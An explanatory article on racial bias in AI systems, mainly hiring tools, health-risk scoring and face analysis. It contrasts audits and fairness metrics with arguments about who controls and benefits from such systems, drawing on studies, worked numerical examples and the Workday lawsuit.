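# Racial bias and power in AI ethics: measuring unfair outcomes versus asking who builds, funds and benefits

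## How race enters an AI system, and the two questions asked about it

Racial bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays racial groups, or in the errors it makes about them. Researchers have reported such differences in software that screens job applicants, scores criminal defendants, recognises faces and supports decisions about medical care. Much of the research takes a measurement approach, in which researchers test a system for gaps between groups and then correct the data, the model or the decisions. Others take a power approach, arguing that the first question should be who controls, funds and benefits from a system, and they treat bias as one symptom of those arrangements. People who favour a race-blind approach disagree with both. They want systems to treat individuals without regard to race and without adjustments meant to change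 how groups fare.

Hiring software illustrates where these positions differ. Suppose a company that runs call centres receives more applications than its recruiters can read, and buys a tool that scores every applicant. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) divided the process of building such a system into steps and described how harm can enter along the way. Their account starts with data collection, which comes after the decision to have a system at all.

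### From purchase to use

The company's managers make that decision, usually with cost in mind, and applicants have no say. Race can enter here too, through the choice of which jobs to automate hiring for. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) observes that employers use personality games and automated video interviews mostly for retail and call-centre workers, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build such tools. The burden therefore falls on lower-income people. Where low-paid applicants are disproportionately Black or Hispanic, it also falls disproportionately on those groups, and comparing scores within the tool would not reveal this.

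Next, someone has to choose what the score predicts. Databases don't record who is a "good employee", so developers pick a stand-in, called a label, such as managers' past ratings or the number of disciplinary notes. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an engineer whose model rarely rates women as suitable candidates. He collects many more records of women, but the model does not change, because the human ratings it learned from were skewed. The same can happen with race. If supervisors watch one group of workers more closely, they will record more of its mistakes, and a model that predicts recorded mistakes will give that group lower scores. Narayanan worries that managers leave the choice of label to technologists, who may settle on whatever is easiest to compute.

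The vendor's data team then gathers the records. A group that makes up 5% of the population supplies few examples even in a representative sample, so the model's predictions about its members will tend to be less reliable. Accurate records can also reflect past patterns in whom the company hired and promoted. People with little authority over the system do much of the labelling. Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera (2020) note in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that underpaid women of colour in the global south do a growing share of it.

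Engineers now train the model, using software to search the records for patterns that predict the label. Even if they delete the column for race, the model can still use race indirectly, because a postcode, a school or a surname can stand in for it. A single model for everyone can also make errors when the same fact means different things in different groups. For instance, a gap in employment may be a poor sign of ability where local employers often lay people off. A vendor that builds on a general-purpose language model instead of training its own inherits choices that the language model's developer made.

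A model's scores lead to rejections only once someone sets a pass mark. Suppose 500 White and 200 Black people apply to a company. With a pass mark of 60, 250 White applicants (50%) and 84 Black applicants (42%) reach an interview, so the Black rate is 84% of the White rate. The company then has fewer vacancies and raises the mark to 75. At that mark, 100 White applicants (20%) and 24 Black applicants (12%) reach an interview, and the ratio drops to 60%. A common rule of thumb in US hiring flags any ratio below four-fifths, so raising the mark moves the company from passing to failing, even though the model and its scores are the same. The person who raised it may have been thinking only about vacancies.

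Race can enter again when the company uses the tool. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an audit that varied the wording of job advertisements in simulated recruitment tasks for downloadable language models. Some models favoured non-White candidates over White ones when the wording was inclusive, but non-White candidates fared worse when it referred to "cultural fit". Whoever writes the advert can therefore change the racial gap in the results.

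Tools meant to assist recruiters also end up deciding for them, which *ECHO* (2025) lists among the sources of bias after release. A recruiter who opens only the top fifty files has let the software reject everyone else. A US lawsuit concerns who made the decision in such a case. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after scores of rejections through its platform. Workday replies that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" (The Next Web, *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules*). It has also argued that its system cannot reject anyone unless the employer takes part (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The court nonetheless found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against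 AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin added that, under California law, a vendor is liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs have yet to prove their claims.

### Race as a recorded category

To check any of these steps for racial bias, an auditor needs some record of applicants' race, which also depends on people's decisions. Racial categories are social and administrative, and they change. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) traces the American ones. Until the 1960 census, interviewers decided a person's race; after that, people chose their own. A 1977 federal directive set five groups, which companies and schools then copied. The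 Office of Management and Budget's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) raised the minimum to seven categories, called them "socio-political constructs", and separated Middle Eastern or North African people from White. Federal agencies have until September 2029 to switch, according to the law firm Ogletree, so for now a Lebanese American may count as White in one federal dataset and not in another. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 against processing the data needed for certain diversity studies, and *Ethnic-based statistics*, from the national statistics office Insee, describes strict legal limits on such statistics. An audit that sorts applicants by recorded race, which is ordinary in the United States, runs into those limits in France.

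Even within one country, the race a person selects on a form may differ from the race a recruiter infers from their surname or accent. Hanna and colleagues suggest using inferred race to study discrimination at work, because that is what the recruiter reacts to. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes a dilemma for designers. A system that learns from population data and ignores race will reflect existing inequality, while a system that uses race must rely on categories that societies built to be unequal.

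### Representation, harm and power

Writers on the subject use "representation" for at least three things, often without saying which:

- **Representation in data** concerns how a group appears in the records a model learns from, for example how many Black employees the call-centre files include.
- **Representation in outputs** is how a system portrays a group, for example whether a tool that drafts candidate summaries describes Black applicants as less professional.
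- **Representation among builders** is how many of a group's members design, own and govern systems.

Progress on one does not guarantee progress on another. The engineer who collected more records of women improved their representation in the data, but the results did not change. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, relays the argument that the shortage of women and Black scholars in computing contributes to discriminatory design. But a company could hire many Black engineers and still train its model on skewed ratings. More data can also be unwelcome. Leavy and colleagues quote the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means to be "more accurately identifiable, in an unjust set of social relations".

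Harms also come in two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a good, such as a job or a loan, or imposes a burden, such as an arrest. The call-centre tool causes this harm if it wrongly screens out a qualified Black applicant. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. Suresh and Guttag cite a search engine that showed advertisements about criminal records disproportionately often when people searched for African American names. This reinforces a stereotype even if nobody acts on it. If a lender acts on it, allocative harm follows. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software. Thirty gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

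Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it burdens one group more than others without a need that justifies it. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent. The pass mark of 75 could lead to such a claim if the score had little to do with answering telephones. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still rely on it, according to CXM (2026), and Mobley is doing so.

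Power in this debate means the ability to decide whether a system exists, what its goal is, who is subject to it and who can contest it. The call-centre company can cancel its contract or ask for a different label, while an applicant may not know there is a score to contest.

### Two questions about one tool

The measurement approach tests whether the call-centre tool treats groups equally. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how language models perform in this role. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models whether fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings should get a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended interviews for candidates with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points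 more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a well-known field experiment with real employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026.

We therefore cannot assume that an old finding of bias against Black applicants holds for a new model. Finding no bias in a model also would not show that a product built on it is unbiased. Gao and colleagues changed only the names in each pair, but a real tool is used with an advert, a cut-off and a recruiter, and the advert's wording alone can change the gap.

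The question in the power approach is "Who decided on it, for whose benefit, and who can say no?" Managers decided to use the call-centre tool, the company saves recruiters' time, and the vendor collects a fee. An applicant can say no only by giving up the chance of the job. A gap of zero between Black and White names would not change any of this or show that the tool works. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its machine-learning tool predicts job performance, though many advertise their bias audits. He cites a test in which journalists added a bookshelf to the background of a recording, and a video-interview product then gave the same recording much higher scores. Such a product could still pass a bias audit if the bookshelf raised scores equally in every racial group.

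Giving applicants' representatives a veto over the tool would not guarantee fair outcomes either. They might approve one that ranks Black applicants lower, because nobody can see a two-point gap by reading individual files, and someone has to compare the results by race to find it.

The dispute took shape between 2016 and 2020. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants far more often than white ones. In a 2017 keynote covered by Gizmodo, the researcher Kate Crawford brought the distinction between allocative and representational harm to a large machine-learning audience. The *Gender Shades* study found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis software was least accurate for darker-skinned women. According to Narayanan, bias became the dominant concern because it gave computer scientists a tractable problem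 and lawyers an existing body of law, appealed to moral intuitions, and threatened companies less than calls for deeper reform did. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum objected in 2018 that work on "solving" bias diverted attention from larger questions. Benjamin published *Race After Technology* in 2019, and Pratyusha Kalluri urged researchers in 2020 to ask how AI shifts power. Zajko recounts that the dispute reached a wider public that June, after an image-sharpening system turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and hundreds of people argued over whether that explanation left out too much.

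The two camps still agree on a good deal. Both accept that AI systems can disadvantage racial groups without anyone intending it, and that records of human decisions are not a neutral account of merit. Hanna and colleagues criticize racial categories but accept that measuring race is important for finding unequal performance. In a standard fairness textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors treat every fairness metric, a number that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups, as a diagnostic that may point to a deeper fault, never as a target to satisfy. Both camps also need outsiders to be able to examine the system. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), asks for assessments of potential bias, as well as transparency and due process for people affected by automated decisions.

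## The case for measuring and correcting racial bias

Supporters of the measurement approach usually compare a biased system with the person who would otherwise make the decision, and people discriminate too. The best-known American evidence, which Gao and colleagues recount, is an experiment that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004. They sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The 1.6-point gap that Gao and colleagues used as their human benchmark comes from a later experiment, in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. A gap that small would be hard to find by interviewing recruiters or reading a few dozen of their decisions.

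This kind of check is much easier with software, because anyone with access can run the software again on the same person. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) asked the hiring-software vendor pymetrics to score a sample of 1,000 past applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs those people had never applied for, which would be impractical with 495 human recruiters.

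A second team can therefore check a measured gap, and engineers can test whether a fix has closed it. A plaintiff can also take it to court. Under US employment law, as Bommasani and colleagues explain, evidence that a tool burdens one group more can be enough to start an investigation, without any proof of how good the rejected applicants were. (Federal agencies have since retreated from such cases.)

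### Two early audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. People with lighter skin made up about 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another, so the researchers built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers grouped people by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and people in one category can have many skin tones.

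| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who looked only at overall accuracy, which was between 88% and 94%, would not have seen that darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of each product's errors. Poor photographs could have explained the disparity, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African pictures alone, which were of consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types. All of the errors Microsoft's software made on those pictures were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru defined accountability as reporting results for each subgroup and "actively working to close performance gaps where they arise".

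The companies closed much of the gap. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error had fallen too, so the improvement did not make the software worse for other users. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's 22.5%. This suggests that public naming made a difference, but nobody had measured those two products earlier, so we can't tell how fast they were improving on their own.

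The follow-up also gave a reason for having outsiders do the measuring. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. The outside auditors found an error rate of 17%.

These results cover a single task and products from 2017 and 2018. They do not measure how accurate current products are, or whether accuracy helps the people police search for with such software.

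The second audit concerned American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to choose which chronically ill patients get access to specially trained nurses and extra appointments. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that the designers of one widely used product followed the common practice of using patients' past spending as a stand-in for their medical needs. Suppose two people are equally ill with diabetes, but one sees a specialist regularly and costs the insurer $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. A model that predicts cost will correctly rank the first person higher on cost, even though both are equally ill.

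Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The health system spent less on caring for Black patients, which lowered their scores. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

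Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had data from a system in live use and could compare its scores with patients' health. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed it. They note that researchers without access to such data can document a disparity but often have to guess at its cause. Here the cause was the choice of cost as the label, which a developer can change.

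### Three ways to define an equal result

The résumé experiments compared how often each group was selected, Buolamwini and Gebru compared how often the software was wrong about each group, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared what the same score meant for each group. Researchers have given each comparison a formula, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) sets out these formulas together.

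Let A be a person's group. Let Y = 1 if the person really has the outcome in question, such as reoffending, and let Ŷ = 1 if the system flags them. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the system flags.

Demographic parity requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The four-fifths rule in US hiring is a looser version of this. Carey and Wu repeat a well-known objection that an employer could satisfy the formula while choosing carefully among White applicants and picking Black applicants at random.

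Equal error rates require two equations to hold. The system must wrongly flag the same share of people without the outcome (the false positive rate), and it must catch the same share of people with it (the true positive rate):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equal predictive value requires a flag to be right equally often in each group:

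P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Each of these sounds like something a fair system should do, but in general no system can do all of them when the groups have different base rates, meaning the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. In each group, a tool catches 60% of the true cases, and 60% of its flags are correct.

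| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Total flagged | 500 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. The tool's designers did nothing to cause this beyond giving both groups the same predictive value and the same true positive rate. To see why, write p for the base rate, t for the share of true cases caught and v for the share of flags that are correct. In a group of n people the tool catches t × p × n true cases. These are a share v of all its flags, so it must flag t × p × n ÷ v people, and a share (1 − v) of them wrongly. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × n people without the outcome gives

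false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If v and t are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. It is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rate will be four times as high in group A as in group B unless the tool makes no false positives.

If the designers instead equalised the error rates, giving group B the same 40% false positive rate as group A, the tool would flag 120 people in group B correctly and 320 wrongly. A flag would be right 60% of the time in group A and 27% of the time in group B. Demographic parity would cause errors even if the tool predicted every outcome perfectly. If the tool must flag 350 people in each group, at least 150 of the flags in group B will be wrong, because only 200 people there have the outcome, and at least 150 true cases in group A will be missed.

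The two sides in the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending tool, used different definitions from among these. ProPublica compared false positive rates, which were far higher for Black defendants. Other researchers, as Carey and Wu recount, looked at the defendants the tool had flagged and found that it met the test of equal predictive value. Both findings could be true because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants, which put them in the position of group A.

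Two mathematical results soon showed that the conflict was general. Alexandra Chouldechova proved it for yes-or-no predictions like those in the table, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version for risk scores. Their version has three conditions. A given score must correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The average score must also be the same in every group, both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. A scoring system can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

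The same arithmetic applies to a judge or a recruiter. A judge whose decisions to detain people are equally accurate for both groups in the table will also more often detain members of group A who would not have reoffended, and no one will know unless someone counts. Metrics are therefore still worth using, even though a vendor can advertise whichever one its product passes. But measurement alone can't settle the matter. Somebody has to decide whether it's worse to detain a person who would not have reoffended or to release one who will, and the answer may be different for a loan or a medical programme.

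The base rates also need scrutiny because records of past offences can reflect biased policing, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020), an article in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, its recorded base rate is too high, and every metric that uses the record has the same error.

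### Recent tests of hiring tools

Most of the recent tests examine language models that rate or select job candidates, and their results differ on which group the models favour. In tests by Gao and colleagues, nine models favoured Black-coded names. According to the literature review in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, An and colleagues (2025) submitted more than 360,000 randomised résumés to leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested software that turns résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and retrieves the closest matches. It favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men did worst.

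Some of this disagreement arises because the studies tested different tasks: Gao and colleagues asked for a "yes" or "no" about a phone interview, which is different from retrieving the closest match. An and colleagues found a penalty for Black men and a bonus for Black women. These partly cancel out when averaged, so a single figure for the racial gap can mislead.

Models from the same company can differ as well. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black-coded names by 3.01 points, the largest gap Gao and colleagues found in either direction, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant gap. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White-coded names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black-coded names in 2024, and roughly zero in 2026. Gao and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that developers first overcorrected in the later training that teaches a model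 how to behave, and then became more precise. They regard a gap in favour of Black candidates as a failure of equal treatment, just like the older gap in favour of White candidates.

If their explanation is right, it supports the measurement approach, since the bias moved by more than two points within a few model releases. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with human recruiters, citing a 2017 meta-analysis of field experiments in which Lincoln Quillian and colleagues found no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time.

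All of these tests used invented candidates. The largest body of evidence on real candidates comes from a study by Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained pymetrics's records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model then labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers were unlikely to consider applicants who were not recommended. The games did not use names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before clients used it.

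When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the tool seemed to pass. It recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%, which is well above four-fifths. They then looked at each position separately, as US guidelines do. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 10.6% fell below four-fifths by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the figure was 15%. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone through. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. In the paper they are shares of applications,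 and the shares of applicants are higher, at 31% and 19%.)

A hiring tool can look fair on average even if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for jobs in finance, as an example from Stanford HAI shows. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but the worked example in its guidance appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. A vendor that followed that example could report a ratio of 90% between groups' selection rates even if its tool rarely recommended Black applicants for some jobs.

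Stanford HAI also says that such tools "increase racial bias". The study can't establish that, because it has no data on how recruiters would have judged the same people. Its closest comparison with human decisions is the experiment by Kline and colleagues, who found discrimination against Black-sounding names in 7% of positions. But Kline's team sent fictitious résumés designed to be equally appealing, while pymetrics scored real people whose game results may have differed for many reasons. Bommasani and colleagues also couldn't check whether the scores predicted good work, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well.

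They did find one clear difference between the software and human hiring. Of the people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics's models rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In Kline's data, the number of candidates rejected by every employer was close to what chance would produce. When many employers buy from one vendor, doing badly in its games hurts a person's chances with all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that this need not leave more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm can change who those ten are, however, and the paper accepts that it would be especially concerning if they came disproportionately from one racial group.

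In practice the choice is often between a recruiter alone and a recruiter with software, and the evidence on whether the software helps is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite some studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and another in which people discriminated more when they had an algorithm's help. *Linguistic Triggers* describes an experiment with 528 participants in which people who screened résumés alongside a racially biased AI followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employer can't count on its recruiters to correct a biased tool, so someone has to find the bias before the recruiters start using it.

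### Small groups

A gap between two groups can be due to chance, especially when one group is small. Suppose a tool passes half of all applicants regardless of race, and 20 Black people apply. We would expect ten to pass. If only seven do, the Black pass rate is 35%, which is 70% of the White rate of 50%, and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. Seven or fewer will pass about 13% of the time by chance. With 500 Black applicants, chance would almost never produce so large a gap.

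Auditors therefore add a significance test, as Bommasani and colleagues did, but then they may miss real disparities. Suppose 150 of 300 White applicants and 14 of 40 Black applicants pass. The ratio is again 70%, but the standard test gives a value of 1.78, below the 1.96 needed for significance, so the auditor reports nothing even if the tool is biased. With large groups, the ratio can miss a disparity that the test detects. If each group has 10,000 applicants, pass rates of 50% and 45% are very unlikely to differ by chance, yet the ratio of 90% satisfies the rule.

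Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should stop comparing a single number with a fixed threshold. Disparities are harder to measure for combinations such as older Black women, because each combination contains fewer people. Ferrara proposes using different tests for large and small groups and reporting the smallest disparity the audit could have detected with its data. For anything smaller, the auditor should say that the data can't settle the question instead of reporting a pass.

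When researchers test many positions, some will look biased by chance. Bommasani and colleagues found that 17.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants before they corrected for this and 10.6% after. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 60% of applicants had not stated it, so the true number of affected positions could well be higher.

Paired tests with invented candidates avoid some of these difficulties, but they need many pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates in a pair different answers in only 1,396 of 24,024 cases. It chose the White-coded name in 953 of those and the Black-coded name in 443. An audit of the same model with 500 pairs would produce about 29 differing answers on average, split 20 to 9. That split is just short of statistical significance, so an employer who ran the audit could easily conclude that the model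 was unbiased.

### Ways to reduce a gap and what they cost

The best remedy for a racial disparity depends on its cause. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, examined 415 papers and found that researchers often confuse two problems. In the first, a model is less accurate for one group, often because it saw too few examples of that group in training. In the second, its predictions depend on group membership, often because group and outcome are correlated in the training data. Some papers cite one problem as their motivation and then address the other.

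More data can help with the first problem. The companies in *Gender Shades* largely credited their improvement to it, although they did not disclose what they had changed. Collecting data costs money and can intrude on people's privacy, for example when a company seeks more photographs of darker-skinned women. More data also does little good when the labels are skewed.

In that case the developer can change what the system predicts. The health-care tool could predict illness instead of spending. This addresses the cause of the disparity and doesn't require treating patients differently by race. But insurers already have billing records, whereas someone would have to agree with others on a measure of illness and collect the data. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that convenient stand-ins like spending may be a source of bias in many other fields.

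Deleting race from the data is easy but rarely removes bias on its own, because other facts can stand in for race. Kusner and Loftus say this leaves a hard choice between removing nearly all the data and keeping biased data. They prefer causal models, which are diagrams of how race, schooling, income and other factors affect one another. A researcher can use such a model to ask whether the system would have decided differently if the same person had belonged to another group. But many different diagrams can fit the same data, so the answer depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

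Developers can also build a fairness metric into training, which penalizes the model for unequal results as well as for wrong predictions. If the outcome really is more common in one group, forcing equal selection rates makes the model less accurate. A model that meets the constraint in training may also fail to meet it in use. In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that it had constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless found adverse impact among real applicants for dozens of positions.

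A simpler method leaves the model unchanged and sets a different cut-off for each group. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the designers could raise the cut-off for group A until only 50 people were wrongly flagged, which would lower the group's false positive rate to 10%. The higher cut-off would also miss more true cases. If the number caught fell from 300 to 150, the tool would find 30% of true cases in group A, compared with 60% in group B. Supporters of the race-blind approach object most to the fact that two people with the same score could get different decisions because of their race.

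Developers can adjust a language model's behaviour through further training. This is relatively easy to do with an existing model, but it can overcorrect, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest. An employer who buys the model can't see what the developer did, so the employer has to test each new version again with its own adverts and cut-offs.

Kusner and Loftus add that some systems, such as predictive policing, should not be built. A more accurate model would leave many ethical concerns unresolved, such as that officers who live elsewhere may have little stake in the neighbourhood they patrol.

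## The case for asking who holds power

Kusner and Loftus present several ways to make a system fairer, and they also ask whether to build one. Supporters of the power approach want researchers to start by asking whether to build a system and who gets to decide.

### Three objections to the focus on bias

Companies and universities were already giving bias a great deal of attention in December 2018. That month, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, by Powles and Nissenbaum, gave three reasons to think this attention was misplaced.

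People who ask who holds power start by arguing that bias is a social problem and that treating it as a computing problem hides its causes. If the call-centre tool learned from supervisors who watch Black workers more closely, engineers can adjust its scores until Black and White applicants pass at the same rate, but that won't change how the supervisors behave. Measurement can get closer to the cause than this argument suggests. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, traced the health-care tool's disparity to its label, but a new label would not explain why the health system had spent less on Black patients.

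Correcting a bias can also do harm. Powles and Nissenbaum give the example of a face recognition system that works poorly on women of colour, who are scarce both in the training data and among the designers. If the designers fix this, they will also improve a surveillance tool and make these women easier to identify. How much this matters depends on who uses the system and for what, since better accuracy could also spare someone a false match.

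The objection they consider most urgent is that work on bias diverts attention from larger questions. They link this to the belief that AI will inevitably spread everywhere. A company that admits its product is biased makes what they call a "strategic concession", because people then argue over how to repair the product and take for granted that they will have it. Relative gains in fairness can count as victories even if they only change who gets hurt. For example, suppose a tool wrongly flags 200 Black people and 100 White people, from groups of equal size. If engineers change it so that it wrongly flags 150 of each, the gap is gone but the tool still wrongly flags 300 people. (Corrections don't always work like this. When companies improved their face-analysis software after *Gender Shades*, overall error fell too.)

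Powles and Nissenbaum want people to consider using a different system, or none. In *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues?*, Ferrari (2018) reports that they call for accountability mechanisms outside companies and for the option to stop any automated system that does serious harm to society.

### Research on the people in charge

In 2020 Pratyusha Kalluri took up this criticism and argued that researchers should ask how an AI system shifts power. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Kalluri argued that AI systems concentrate control in a few hands when they could give people more say over decisions made about them. Kalluri also argued, in the same summary, that a field that believes it is neutral will fail to notice biased data and will build systems that serve the powerful.

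We can apply the question to the call-centre tool by comparing who could decide what before and after the purchase. Before the purchase, each recruiter chose whom to interview, and an applicant could ask that recruiter for a reason. With the tool, the vendor's choices affect applicants to all of its clients, and the recruiter may be unable to explain a score. Control has moved from the recruiters to the vendor and the managers who hired it, regardless of the pass rates by race. This shift isn't obviously bad, because some recruiters discriminate.

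*Studying up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) proposed that fairness researchers turn their attention to people with authority. The term comes from Laura Nader, who wanted her fellow anthropologists to study the elites they had neglected. The paper applied the idea to pretrial risk assessment, in which software scores arrested people to help a judge decide whether to release them before trial.

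*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes a model that scores judges instead of defendants. Tools for defendants often predict "failure to appear" in court. This model predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution, which the researchers defined as any bail decision that kept a person in jail for more than 48 hours. In the place they studied, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review the decision if the person was still in jail 24 hours later. The researchers treated any longer stay as detention on unaffordable bail without due process. They took most of their data from court records and searched the web for judges' ages, marital status and education, which courts record for defendants but not for judges.

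The model scored 79% on area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case of "failure" above a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing would score 50%. The team compared the model's score with 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants, and 65% for COMPAS. The comparison is weak because the COMPAS figure is for accuracy, not area under the curve, and the tools predict different events from different records. The label is also open to dispute, because it seems to count a judge as violating the Constitution even if the judge held the required review and had lawful grounds to keep the person in jail.

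The model was never meant for use in court, however. MIT Media Lab's *Judicial Risk Assessment* calls the project "speculative", and *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) describes it as more of a thought exercise than a practical tool. A judge who objects to being labelled so crudely has much the same complaint as a defendant whose arrest record is treated as a measure of how dangerous they are. The team's experience with getting data is also evidence about power. It had planned a different study of judges' bail decisions, which stopped when the state decided that using its own data to study judges was too politically risky.

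The strictest judges in New York City are more than twice as likely to demand bail as the most lenient. Movva recounts that Sam Corbett-Davies, who studies algorithmic fairness, cited this figure when arguing for risk scores. Movva instead sees it as a reason to study how judges behave.

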